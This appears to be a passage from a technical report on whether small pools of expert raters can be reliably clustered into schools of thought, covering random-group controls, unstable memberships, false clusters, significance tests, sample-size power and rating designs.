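Better predictions do not show that each cluster contains the right people. A clustered model has more parameters than a single model, and a vote among several models often beats one model whatever data they were trained on. Clustering also pools data from annotators who contributed few labels. In the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one annotator labelled 7,982 posts and another only 676. Belay and colleagues attribute part of their improvement to merging such contributions, but merging annotators at random would also help.

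Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, used random groups as the necessary control in a study of 5,002 people who had rated online comments for toxicity. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each person. They added a layer for each demographic group, then shuffled people among the groups while keeping the group sizes the same. For the 23 non-binary annotators, the macro-F1 score was 56.3 without groups, 56.8 with real gender groups and 58.0 with random ones. No differences between models were statistically significant. Without the random groups, the rise from 56.3 to 56.8 might have looked like a small benefit of knowing someone's gender.

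This result concerns declared groups, and the model already had a layer for each person, so little variation was left for the groups to explain. Clusters based on the ratings themselves might improve predictions more. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that language models usually predicted people's labels better from annotator identifiers than from demographic details, which suggests that past ratings carry information that demographics do not.

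Chakraborty et al., Shashidhar et al. and Belay et al. did not report training models on random clusters. Kim et al. used random clusters to check whether their method grouped similar users, but not when they compared the resulting robot behaviour. Therefore, none of these four studies can separate the benefit of grouping like-minded raters from the benefit of having several models.

In the example pool, an analyst could run the control as follows.

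1. Set aside three of each rater's 15 ratings before clustering. If these ratings helped form the clusters, the test would be too easy.
2. Cluster the raters and train the models on the other 288 ratings.
3. Measure how many of the 72 held-out ratings the models predict.
4. Shuffle the raters among clusters of the same sizes, retrain and measure again. Repeat this many times.
5. Rotate the held-out ratings until each of the 360 has served as a test.

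Even with all 360 ratings, the difference in accuracy between two methods would have a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. With strong schools, clusters should beat a single average by about nine points, which the analyst could detect. With weak schools, the best possible gain is about 2.6 points, and chance could easily hide it or produce a gain of the same size.

### How one reassignment changes the training data

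Predictions also get worse if a small change in the clusters changes what the models have to learn. If an analyst divides the example pool into four clusters of six raters, each cluster has an average of 1.5 ratings per item, and about 18% of items have no rating from a given cluster.

When one rater moves out of a cluster, the cluster loses one rating on each of 15 items. On average, that rater was the cluster's only judge of 3.6 of these items and one of two judges of another 5.9, so the move leaves the cluster with at most one rating on more than nine of the 15. With two clusters of 12 raters, this would be true of only three items.

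A single move can reverse which paper a reward model learns to prefer. Consider one cluster's ratings of two papers:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Approval with A | Approval without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | Approve | Reject | | | 50% | 0% |
| Paper 2 | Reject | | Approve | Reject | 33% | 50% |

The cluster's model learns that paper 1 is better while rater A belongs to the cluster and learns the opposite after A leaves, although no rater has changed their mind. The retrained model may then fit other raters differently, causing them to change clusters too. A's place in the cluster could depend on odds as narrow as 8 to 7.

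### Softer memberships

Defenders of clustered models reply that raters need not belong entirely to one cluster. Kim and colleagues give each rater a weight of 1 in the assigned cluster and 0.05 in every other cluster, so a small cluster's estimate still draws a little on the other raters' data. A model can also weight raters by their probability of belonging to each cluster, or pull each cluster's estimate towards the average of the whole pool, which is called partial pooling.

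Suppose that paper 1 also has four ratings from outside the cluster, two approvals and two rejections, and that A's membership probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45. The cluster's target for paper 1 changes as follows:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater in one cluster | 50% | 0% |
| Weight of 0.05 in other clusters | 50% | 12% |
| Three imaginary ratings at the pool average | 50% | 37.5% |
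| Membership probabilities as weights | 35% | 31% |

The last row assumes that B certainly belongs to the cluster and the four outsiders certainly do not. Probability weights reduce the swing most, but the overconfident probabilities typical of small pools would behave much like firm assignments.

Some evidence supports sharing. When Kim and colleagues removed the small weights, average user satisfaction fell in all four simulated environments, by 0.008 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the least satisfied 30% of users, it fell by as much as 0.117. Xu and Jurgens also cite a comparison in which partial pooling gave the best balance between fitting individual annotators and generalising to new data.

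But soft membership does not always help. *L2CU* reports that using only a person's best-matching profile gave better predictions on every dataset than averaging the profiles. The two findings are compatible, because Kim and colleagues share data during training but give each user the program of a single cluster. A model could learn from everyone and then use only one cluster for each prediction.

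Other systems rely even less on fixed clusters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that separate reward models for groups usually rely on those groups being stable and coherent, while real preferences may be more fluid. *MiCRo* (2025) weights each component model according to the question, so a person can side with one group on interpretability and another on governance. *PrefMoE* (2026) combines several expert models and reports almost constant performance as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100, with the total number of comparisons fixed. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives each user a personal mixture of shared reward functions, but using two shared functions instead of one improved its predictions only slightly.

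The more information the clusters share, the less the predictions depend on who belongs to which cluster. This protects predictions in a small pool from unstable assignments, but it weakens the argument for having clusters. An analyst who reports a gain from soft clusters should therefore compare them with a model that shares information between raters without grouping them.

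## The view that small pools should not be divided at all

Sceptics would treat a small pool as one group unless the evidence for several is strong. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that many clustering algorithms, including k-means, return clusters even from data that contain none. Experts may also disagree only by degree rather than fall into distinct groups. Wrong divisions can also do harm, because a journal that uses them assigns real people to factions that may not exist.

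### A bell curve split in half

Suppose raters' opinions follow a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most raters are moderates, and no gap divides them. With K = 2, k-means cuts the curve at its mean. The average opinion is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in the upper half and −0.80 in the lower half, so the two centres lie 1.6 standard deviations apart. The split accounts for 2/π ≈ 64% of the variance, even though the raters do not form separate groups.

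Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, give the general formula for bell-shaped data with several dimensions:

unexplained share = 1 − (2/π) × (variance along the widest dimension / total variance)

With one dimension, this gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. False clusters look more impressive as more of the variance falls along one dimension, such as a range from relaxed to alarmed.

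Other common measures also make the split look convincing. The standard deviation within each half is 0.60, so the clusters are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. The average silhouette is about 0.55, above the usual threshold of 0.5. In a pool of 24, a t-test comparing the halves would give a p-value of about two in a million.

The t-test fails because it assumes that the analyst chose the groups before seeing the opinions. *Two-cluster test* (2025) describes the same failure in another standard test, which returned a p-value of 0 for two groups that came from a single cluster. It proposes a replacement that accounts for the clustering step.

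### Latent classes from one lopsided group

Mixture models can also produce false groups because they usually assume that each class follows a bell curve, so a single group with a lopsided distribution may look like several classes. For example, if alarm about AI followed an exponential distribution, most raters would be near zero, with fewer at each higher level. A narrow class near zero and a wide class above it would fit this shape much better than one bell curve. A rough calculation suggests that, if a survey measured opinions exactly, BIC, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, would on average favour two classes in a pool of only about 20 raters. Adding raters makes the error more likely, because the poor fit of the single curve becomes clearer.

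Such classes can also mislead later analyses. The estimates within each class mean little, and the classes may hide real relationships between variables or create false ones.

More flexible models reduce the problem. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* compares four models that group people by how their scores change over time. Only the one that allowed classes to be both skewed and heavy-tailed kept false positives below 5% at every sample size.

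Approve-or-reject ratings raise a problem similar to the one in the comparison with shuffled tables. Raters who are close together on a continuous range agree more often than a single class predicts, so a latent class model needs extra classes to reproduce their agreement.

### A smooth version of the example pool

Sceptics can argue that a smooth range of opinion would produce the same agreement rates as two weak schools in the example pool. Suppose each rater has a personal probability of following the first school's verdict on a contested item, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The upper half of the raters averages 0.65 and the lower half 0.35, so two raters from the same half agree on 54.5% of contested items, and two from opposite halves agree on 45.5%.

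The closest match to strong schools is a range from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of the 24 raters would split their verdicts each way if everyone judged seven contested items.

| Verdicts for one school and the other | Weak schools | Range from 0.2 to 0.8 | Strong schools | Range from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 and 1 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| 5 and 2 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
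| 4 and 3 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

By a rough calculation, an analyst who knew both schools' verdicts and used the most powerful test of these counts, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would distinguish weak schools from the smooth range only about 12% of the time. For strong schools, the figure is about half the time. A real analyst would also have to estimate the verdicts and would do worse. So for weak schools, the sceptics are right that data from 24 raters cannot establish whether the pool has groups.

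### Testing one group against several

SigClust, a popular test in biology, compares the real data with simulated single-group data, as M3C does, but it measures how tight two clusters are instead of how stable they are. Keefe and Marron (2023), in *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters*, describe how it works:

1. Divide the data into two clusters with k-means.
2. Calculate the cluster index, which is the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres divided by the sum of squared distances to the overall mean.
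3. Simulate 100 or 1,000 datasets from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same variances, and cluster each one in the same way.
4. Report clusters if the real index is lower than almost all the simulated ones.

This procedure handles the split bell curve correctly, because the real and simulated indices would both be about 0.36. But Keefe and Marron note that, strictly speaking, SigClust tests whether the data follow a bell curve. A significant result could therefore come from a single group with another shape.

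The test's results can also depend heavily on how it estimates variances and correlations. Helgeson and Bair simulated 100 datasets, each with 200 cases and no clusters, in which some variables were correlated. SigClust reported clusters in 0, 30 or 89 of them, depending on the estimation method. In another simulation, with 100 cases and 10,000 variables, all three versions of the test missed a real cluster of 30 cases in each of ten datasets. Shen, Bhamidi and Liu call the significance of clustering an open question, especially when there are few cases and many variables. The example pool has 24 cases and 60 variables.

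Small minorities are especially hard to detect. Keefe and Marron simulated an elongated cloud of 60 points with two distant outliers. The true grouping had a cluster index of 0.67, but cutting the cloud in half gave a lower index of 0.43, so k-means split the cloud and the SigClust result was not significant. When they gave small clusters more weight, the test detected the outliers easily. They recommend trying three weights and keeping the strongest result. That would raise the risk of a false alarm unless the analyst also kept the strongest of the three results for every simulated dataset.

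Significance tests are also hard to apply to rating tables. SigClust's software does not accept missing values, according to CRAN's *Statistical Significance of Clustering*, and three-quarters of the example pool's cells are empty. Approvals and rejections also do not follow a bell curve. Helgeson and Bair's alternative looks for more than one peak, but they warn that it does not suit categorical data. *Significance-Based Categorical Data Clustering* (2022) lists only one earlier significance method designed for such data. An analyst would probably have to build a test for the rating table, and even a significant result would not validate every cluster in the partition.

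### Searching for raters who agree

An analyst who searches through enough groups of raters will find some that agree by chance. If 24 raters judged the same 15 papers by tossing coins, five raters picked at random would be unanimous on about one paper. But the pool contains 42,504 possible groups of five, and the most unanimous of these would agree on about six papers. Readers who saw only that group might think its members shared a standard.

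Vach, Ganss and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion*, used such a search on real ratings. In the original study, 61 dentists, dental students and scientists looked at 49 worn tooth surfaces and judged whether the dentine, the layer beneath the enamel, was exposed. Vach and colleagues measured agreement within a group with

s₄ = (average of (pₐ − p̄)⁴)^(1/4)

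Here pₐ is the percentage of the group that judged surface *a* exposed, and p̄ is the average of these percentages over all surfaces. The score is high when the group is nearly unanimous on many surfaces. A computer checking a million subsets of the raters per second would need about 73,000 years to get through all 2.3 × 10¹⁸, so Vach and colleagues started with pairs, added one rater at a time and kept only the most promising groups.

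The analysis produced four clusters, with 15, 5, 5 and 6 raters, and left 30 raters unassigned. Each cluster was unanimous on 25 or 26 surfaces. This is weak evidence that the raters within each of the three small clusters share a standard. A rough calculation suggests that five independent raters picked at random would be unanimous on about 15 surfaces, because some surfaces were easy. The most unanimous of the six million possible groups of five might agree on nearly 30.

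Chance is a less likely explanation for the cluster of 15, since so many independent raters would rarely all agree. Its members were also unusually accurate, averaging 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.76 for all raters. Yet the 15 most accurate raters agreed with each other less than any of the groups that Vach and colleagues defined in advance, such as students or specialists. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain the cluster's agreement, which could reflect a shared approach, the search that found the cluster, or both.

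Vach and colleagues acknowledge that many groups differing by one or two raters would score almost as well, and that it is hard to tell whether the findings exceed chance. A fair comparison would run the same search on simulated raters who are as strict as the real ones but judge independently. Without such checks, analysing disagreement can resemble what Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022) call "a high-tech form of tea-leaf-reading" in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*.

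### Placing raters on a scale

Instead of dividing the pool, an analyst can give each rater a position on a continuous scale. Researchers who study legislatures call this an ideal-point model, and those who study exams call it an item-response model. A common version is

P(rater i approves item j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(bⱼθᵢ − aⱼ))

θᵢ is the rater's position, aⱼ is how hard the item is to approve, and bⱼ is how strongly the item divides raters along the scale. A negative bⱼ means that approval falls as θ rises. For an item with a = 0 and b = 2, raters at −1, 0 and 1 approve with probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%. If b = 0, position makes no difference. A second scale can capture a separate disagreement, for example about theory and experiments.

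An editor can use these positions on the scale without deciding whether the reviewers form distinct schools. Two reviewers who are far apart on the scale will tend to bring different views to a contested paper, whether or not other reviewers fall between them.

Some supporters of clusters regard groups as a convenient approximation to a continuous range. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) tested this idea on models of change over time and found that the approximation could be poorer under conditions common in practice, including small samples. It is therefore less dependable in small expert pools.

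### Adjusting for strictness and reliability

A simpler alternative is to keep one pool and correct for differences between individual raters. Partial pooling works for single raters as well as for clusters:

adjusted approval rate = (approvals + m × pool rate) / (ratings + m)

Here m is the number of imaginary ratings added at the pool average. If raters' true approval rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the appropriate m is about 24. A rater who approved 12 of 15 papers would then have an adjusted rate of (12 + 12) / (15 + 24) = 62% instead of 80%, and an editor would treat this person as somewhat lenient.

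In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) model annotators' reliability as well as their strictness. They assume that every item has a hidden correct rating and estimate how often each annotator gives each possible rating when a particular rating is correct. Priors keep these estimates from becoming extreme. An item's final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that each is correct.

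Bonagiri and colleagues' method worked best with many annotators who often disagreed. In one dataset, 65 people had judged answers from six AI systems, with about seven ratings per answer. Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly dropped some annotators and ranked the systems again. The systems' ranks had an average standard deviation of 0.197, compared with 0.259 under majority vote. But in a dataset with only two annotators and 39 medical summaries, their method was less stable than majority vote, with an average standard deviation of 0.587 compared with 0.503.

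Simulations showed a similar limit on the number of ratings per item:

| Ratings per item | Error with majority vote (× 1,000) | Error with STABLEVAL (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.78 | 5.71 |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.36 |
| 7 | 1.73 | 1.44 |

The example pool averages six ratings per item, but about seven of its 60 items would have three or fewer. Modelling individual raters may therefore improve scores for most items but worsen them for the items with the fewest ratings.

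### What an undivided pool can hide

Defenders of clusters reply that continuous models need at least as much data. For the example pool, a one-scale model has a position for each of 24 raters and two numbers for each of 60 items. Fixing the scale's origin and unit leaves 142 quantities to estimate from 360 ratings, more than the 121 in a latent class model with two clusters. A second scale raises the total to about 220. Each rater's position would also be uncertain, and an editor who ignored that could choose two reviewers who only appear to be far apart.

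In an undivided pool, a small, coherent minority can also look like a few careless raters. Suppose that three of the 24 raters form a strong school. They match the majority's verdict on 80% of uncontested items but only 20% of contested ones, for an average of 50%. A model that assumes one correct rating per item would treat their verdicts as random and give them almost no weight. Yet the three agree with each other 68% of the time, as often as members of the larger school do. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that their method could obscure genuine minority views if analysts use it with too little data.

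A single scale can fail in a different way when there are three schools. The model makes approval rise or fall steadily along the scale, so it cannot represent papers that only the school in the middle rejects. A second scale solves this, but a small pool may not have enough ratings to estimate it.

Rival schools may also reject a shared scale. If one school values a paper for its proofs and another dismisses proofs about idealised systems, there may be no correct rating for both to approach. The model's estimate of a rater's reliability would then measure how closely that rater conforms to the larger school.

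Homan and colleagues found a simple example of incompatible standards in a dataset of labelled photographs. Annotators often disagreed on whether a picture showed a muffin, but very few answered "don't know". Homan and colleagues suggest that the word itself caused the disagreement, since "muffin" means a sweet cake in North America and a flat bread in Britain. If so, the annotators were using two definitions, and no position between them would describe what either group meant.

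## How many raters and shared items clustering needs

Whether an analyst can find or rule out clusters in a small pool depends heavily on how many items its raters have both judged. If each rater judges m of M items at random, two raters share m²/M items on average, which is 15²/60 = 3.75 in the example pool. About 20% of the 276 pairs share two items or fewer, and about two pairs share none.

### Comparing two raters

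On average, two members of the same strong school agree on 68% of items, and two members of opposite schools agree on 50%. The observed agreement rate varies around these values with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected rate and n is the number of shared items.

| Shared items | Standard error | Gap between 68% and 50%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
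| 15 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 3.0 |

With four shared items, a same-school pair agrees on more items than an opposite-school pair only 57% of the time. They tie 24% of the time, and the opposite-school pair agrees on more items the other 19%. If everyone rated all 60 items, the same-school pair would agree on more items about 98% of the time.

Weak schools are much harder to detect. The gap in agreement is only 4.5 percentage points, which is about 0.7 standard errors even when two raters share all 60 items. Comparing two raters from weak schools on 60 items is therefore about as uninformative as comparing two from strong schools on four items.

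### What pooling can and cannot add

Clustering methods do better than this because they combine many comparisons. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2013) studied such methods for like-or-dislike ratings in a mostly empty table, in *Jointly Clustering Rows and Columns of Binary Matrices*. One method groups each rater with the most similar others and works if the average overlap exceeds some constant times log n, where n is the number of raters. A second method searches for the partition with the fewest disagreements inside clusters. It needs only the overlap times the cluster size to exceed a constant times log n, but this is proven only for ratings without random errors.

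A larger cluster of like-minded raters can therefore partly make up for a lack of shared items. In the example pool, the overlap multiplied by the cluster size is 3.75 × 12 = 45, well above log 24 ≈ 3.2. This does not guarantee that clustering will succeed with 24 raters, because the theory leaves the constants unspecified and concerns large tables.

Pooling also cannot make up for having few judgments from each rater. Even an analyst who knew both schools' verdicts would still misplace about 3% of raters in strong schools and 20% in weak ones, as in the earlier calculation.

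Lyu and Gu (2025), in *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery*, showed how this minimum error shrinks as items are added. If the two schools approve an item with probabilities p and q, the item multiplies the error by roughly

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

This factor is 0.80 for a contested item in strong schools and 0.95 in weak ones, so each further contested item removes about a fifth of the remaining error if the schools are strong, but only about a twentieth if they are weak. This holds for large, complete tables. In short ones, the error falls somewhat faster.

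In practice the analyst also has to estimate the schools' verdicts, from about three ratings per school on each item. The majority of three members gets the verdict wrong 10% of the time in a strong school and 28% in a weak one. On a contested item, one wrong estimate hides the disagreement between the schools. On an uncontested item, it creates a disagreement that does not exist. Suppose that the analyst places each rater in the school whose estimated verdicts that rater matches more often. By a rough calculation, the share of misplaced raters is then:

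| | Strong schools | Weak schools |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst knows the schools' verdicts | 3% | 20% |
| Analyst estimates them from three ratings per school | 9% | 37% |

In a pool of 24, that means about two misplaced raters if the schools are strong and nine if they are weak, compared with 12 if raters were assigned by coin toss. The earlier figures of one and five were a best case. Even the new figures are optimistic, because they assume that the analyst knows every other rater's school.

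A cluster's verdicts can be harder to get right than its membership. *A Channel Coding Perspective of Collaborative Filtering* (2009) analyses large tables with just enough ratings to recover everything, and finds that mistakes in filling in a cluster's verdicts are much more likely than mistakes in forming the clusters. An editor might therefore have roughly the right groups and still be wrong about what each group thinks of a particular paper.

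### How often simulations detect real groups

The most direct evidence on sample size comes from Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*. They measured the distance between groups by their separation, which counts the distance between cluster centres in units of the spread within a cluster. Differences on separate variables (δ) add up as

separation = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

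Four variables that each differ by one standard deviation therefore give a separation of 2.

To measure power, the chance of detecting groups that really exist, Dalmaijer and colleagues simulated 10 to 160 people in bell-shaped groups. Each person had two uncorrelated measurements and no missing data. They generated 100 datasets for each setting and counted groups as detected if the average silhouette was at least 0.5. They compared k-means with fuzzy clustering, which gives each person a degree of membership in every cluster. With two equal groups, the detection rates were:

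| Total people | K-means, separation 3 | Fuzzy, separation 3 | K-means, separation 4 | Fuzzy, separation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 77% | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 55% | 82% | 92% | 98% |
| 40 | 38% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| 80 | 22% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| 160 | 22% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people per expected group. With groups of 20, k-means has adequate power if the separation is about 4, and fuzzy clustering does if it is about 3. Larger groups add little power. For two groups, that means at least 40 people, which is close to the 45 at which Zabala and Pascual's bootstrap became very accurate.

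At a separation of 3, k-means detects groups less often as the sample grows, probably because the average silhouette is slightly below the 0.5 threshold. Silhouettes vary more in small samples, so they exceed the threshold by chance more often than in large ones. Chance can also produce detections when the groups barely differ. With ten people and a separation of 1, k-means "detected" two groups in 22% of datasets, although the combined population has a single peak.

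The high detection rates for tiny samples are therefore not good evidence that tiny samples suffice. Dalmaijer and colleagues found no false alarms in data with one group, but they tested this only with 120 people and two uncorrelated measurements. By the same threshold, the earlier one-dimensional bell curve would count as two clusters, because splitting it in half gives a silhouette of about 0.55.

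Clustering needs larger samples when groups are unequal in size. With 20 people split 90% to 10%, k-means detected groups at a separation of 4 only 64% of the time. Dalmaijer and colleagues advise recruiting until the smallest group has 20 to 30 members. If a school makes up three in 24 raters, reaching 20 members would require at least 160 raters.

### Empty cells and many items

The strong schools in the example pool seem to pass this test. Their approval rates on each contested item differ by 0.6, which is 1.5 times the within-school standard deviation of 0.4. Over the 7.5 contested items that a rater judges, the separation is 1.5 × √7.5 = 4.1. It would be 8.2 if everyone judged all 60 items. For weak schools, the separations are 1.7 and 3.4.

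But a separation of 4 is easier to detect in two complete measurements than when it is spread over many items. With two measurements, the analyst has to estimate only four numbers to locate both centres, and every person contributes to them. In the example pool, the analyst has to estimate 120 approval probabilities from 360 ratings.

Random variation on many items also lowers the silhouette. If all 24 raters judged all 60 items, two members of a strong school would disagree on about 19 of them and members of opposite schools on 30. The Euclidean distance between two raters is the square root of the number of disagreements, or about 4.4 within a school and 5.5 between schools. The average silhouette is then only about 0.2, even though an analyst could tell the schools apart almost perfectly. Dalmaijer and colleagues saw the same problem with 15 variables. In one set of tests with two equal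 groups, no dataset reached a silhouette of 0.5 until they compressed the variables into two dimensions.

They recommend doing this with multidimensional scaling, which places people on a map so that the distances between them resemble those in the data. The method raised the separation by about 1 in their simulations. But it needs a usable distance between every pair of people, and in the example pool most of those distances would be based on only two to five shared items.

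Dalmaijer (2023), in *Tutorial*, extended the simulations to many more variables and looked for the smallest samples with 90% power. Some older rules require more people as the number of variables grows. One asks for 70 people per variable, which would mean 4,200 raters for the 60 items in the pool. Dalmaijer found that measuring more variables can reduce the number of people required, as long as the groups differ on them. The minimum sizes for two equal groups included:

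| Average difference per variable | K-means | Latent class analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 standard deviations | 30 people per group, 36 variables | 100 per group, 36 variables |
| 0.33 standard deviations | 30 per group, 225 variables | No reliable detection |

The two rows roughly match the two versions of the example pool. Averaged over contested and uncontested items, strong schools differ by 0.75 standard deviations per item and weak schools by 0.31. The latent class model is the natural one for approve-or-reject ratings, and on these figures a pool with 12 raters per school is far too small for it. But its results aren't directly comparable with those for k-means, because the latent class model needed a better BIC than a one-group model, despite the penalty for extra parameters, while k-means only needed a silhouette of 0.5.

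The tutorial also cannot show that 12 raters per school are too few for k-means, because the smallest size Dalmaijer tried was 30 per group. All the simulated data were again complete.

### A threshold for perfect recovery

Theory can cover cases with fewer people than variables. Ndaoud (2018), in *Sharp optimal recovery in the two-component Gaussian Mixture Model*, calculated the separation at which a method can place everyone correctly. For n people and p variables with bell-shaped noise, it is

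separation = 2 × √(log n × (1 + √(1 + 2p/(n log n))))

In large samples, perfect recovery is very likely above this threshold and impossible to guarantee below it. For 24 raters and 60 items, the formula gives a threshold of 5.8. An analyst who knew the cluster centres in advance would need 5.0, so estimating them raises the requirement by about 15%.

With a complete table, strong schools pass easily (8.2) and weak schools do not (3.4). If half the items were contested, the formula implies that everyone would have to judge about 26 items for strong schools and about 240, or roughly 5,700 reviews, for weak ones. The second number is large partly because each added item raises the threshold as well as the separation. These numbers are only a guide, because the theory assumes far more than 24 people and ratings that follow a bell curve, which approve-or-reject ratings do not.

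An editor does not need perfect recovery. Ndaoud also gives an effective signal strength, which determines roughly how many people the best method would misplace:

effective signal = s² / √(s² + p/n)

Here s is half the separation. For weak schools with a complete table, in which all 24 raters judge all 60 items, s is 1.7 and the effective signal is 1.3, which corresponds to misplacing about 10% of raters. An analyst who knew the verdicts would misplace about 4%. Clustering could therefore work tolerably well even for weak schools, but the 1,440 reviews would cost $720,000 to $2.88 million at the Alignment Journal's planned fees.

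More clusters require more separation. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension*, summarise the known limits for placing people better than chance. When there are many variables per person, the square of the required separation grows in proportion to

√(p × K × log K / n)

Going from two clusters to four increases the required separation between clusters by about 40%. Doubling the number of raters reduces it by only 16%.

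Carpentier and Verzelen focus mainly on the further problem that fast algorithms may need more separation between clusters than an exhaustive search would. This matters little for small pools, because a computer can check all of the roughly 8.4 million ways to divide 24 raters into two clusters. Small pools are limited instead by a lack of ratings.

### Ways to spend 360 ratings

With a fixed budget, the analyst can still choose who rates what. The table compares several designs that each use 360 ratings. As before, the error rates are rough and assume the analyst knows the other raters' schools, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting results.

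| Design | Average overlap | Ratings per item from each school | Misplaced, strong schools | Misplaced, weak schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 raters, 15 random items each | 3.75 | 3 | 9% | 37% |
| 36 raters, 10 random items each | 1.7 | 3 | 12% | 38% |
| 12 raters, 30 random items each | 15 | 3 | 2% | 30% |
| 24 raters, the same 15 items | 15 | 12 | 4% | 29% |
| 24 raters, the same 15 items, all contested | 15 | 12 | Under 1% | 17% |

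Adding raters without adding ratings makes the clusters worse, since each person judges fewer contested items. Halving the number of raters improves the clusters but leaves 12 experts without a cluster and requires 30 reviews from each of the others. It also makes small schools of thought easy to miss. If one expert in eight holds a view, a random pool of 12 has a 45% chance of including at least two who hold it, compared with 82% for a pool of 24 and 95% for a pool of 36.

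Having everyone judge the same 15 items mainly improves the estimates of the schools' verdicts, because each estimate rests on 12 ratings instead of three. This common core, which would also suit Q methodology, helps to describe small schools too, because all the members of a school of three would judge every item, whereas random assignment would leave 42% of items with no rating from that school.

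The disadvantage is that 45 of the 60 papers get no review. As a compromise, every rater could judge six core papers and nine drawn at random from the other 54. Two raters would then share an average of 6 + 9²/54 = 7.5 papers, twice the present figure, and the other 54 papers would still get an average of four ratings each.

A few very active raters could provide overlap instead. *Collaborative Filtering with Information-Rich and Information-Sparse Entities* (Zhu, Ying and colleagues, 2014) showed that websites can recover clusters from far fewer ratings if each cluster includes at least two users who rate many items. A website can then compare other users with these active users instead of with each other. In the example pool, two raters from each school could judge all 60 items, using 240 ratings and leaving six for each of the other 20 raters. Those 20 would share six items with each active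 rater, but only about three of the six would be contested. Even an analyst who knew the strong schools' verdicts would misplace 10% of these 20 raters. The approach suits large websites better than small expert pools, where the aim is to place every rater.

The last row of the table shows how much choosing contested papers helps. Graf, Thuot and Verzelen (2025), in *Clustering Items through Bandit Feedback*, developed a method that automates this choice when there are two groups. Applied to raters, it would first find someone who differs clearly from a reference rater, then find a question that separates the two, and spend the remaining budget putting that question to everyone. Graf and colleagues assume that asking again produces an independent answer. An expert who reviews the same paper twice will probably remember the first verdict, so an editor would need several contested papers instead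 of one.

Earlier ratings can help find contested papers. Suppose three members of each strong school have judged every paper. A contested paper then receives two, three or four approvals out of six 89% of the time, and an uncontested one 34% of the time. If an editor picks 15 papers with such split votes, about 11 will be contested, compared with an average of 7.5 in a random pick. Some real papers split raters because they are hard to judge, and these would not help separate the schools. Choosing papers that raters disagreed on also changes what the clusters represent, so the clusters may not predict disagreement on ordinary submissions.

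Advice from annotation projects conflicts on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting a panel's labels. Spreading the budget across items was better in all 15 comparisons, significantly so in 14. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparisons of two AI models could be more reproducible with as many as 100 ratings per item.

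None of these studies tried to group raters. The closest is *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), which accounted for how the same raters behave across items. On one dataset, this raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100. An editor who wants only an average score for each paper may do well to collect a few reviews on each of many papers, but finding schools of thought as well requires reviewers to have papers in common.

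## Whether the data can settle the number of clusters

The sample-size calculations assumed that the analyst knew there were two schools. With real ratings, the analyst has to choose the number of clusters, K, and can't do so by fit alone, because 24 clusters of one rater each fit any table perfectly. Each rule for choosing K therefore has its own criterion for when an extra cluster is worthwhile, and three of the six main rules cannot select K = 1.

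| Rule | What the analyst looks for | Can K be 1? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average silhouette | The highest average silhouette | No | Often two |
| Gap statistic | Tighter clusters than in data without groups | Yes | One if clusters overlap, too many if they are elongated |
| BIC | The best fit after a penalty for parameters | Yes | One if each cluster needs many parameters |
| Prediction strength | The largest K that half the pool can predict in the other half | Yes | Too few in small pools |
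| Bootstrap instability | The least change between resamples | No | Far too many if the analyst allows large K |
| Normalised instability | The least change relative to chance | No | Errors in both directions |

### Distances within and between clusters

The silhouette rule assumes that good clusters are compact and far apart. With strong schools and a complete table, splitting one school at random would lower the average silhouette from about 0.20 to about 0.10, because members of that school would be as close to the other half as to their own. The rule would therefore correctly choose two clusters over three. But the silhouette is undefined for K = 1, so the rule returns at least two clusters for any table, including one filled by coin tosses. Akhanli and Hennig note that in many applications it picks two, the smallest number it can.

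The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) introduced, allows K = 1 by comparing the real data with simulated data that have no groups. If W is the total spread within K clusters, then

gap(K) = average log W in simulated data − log W in real data

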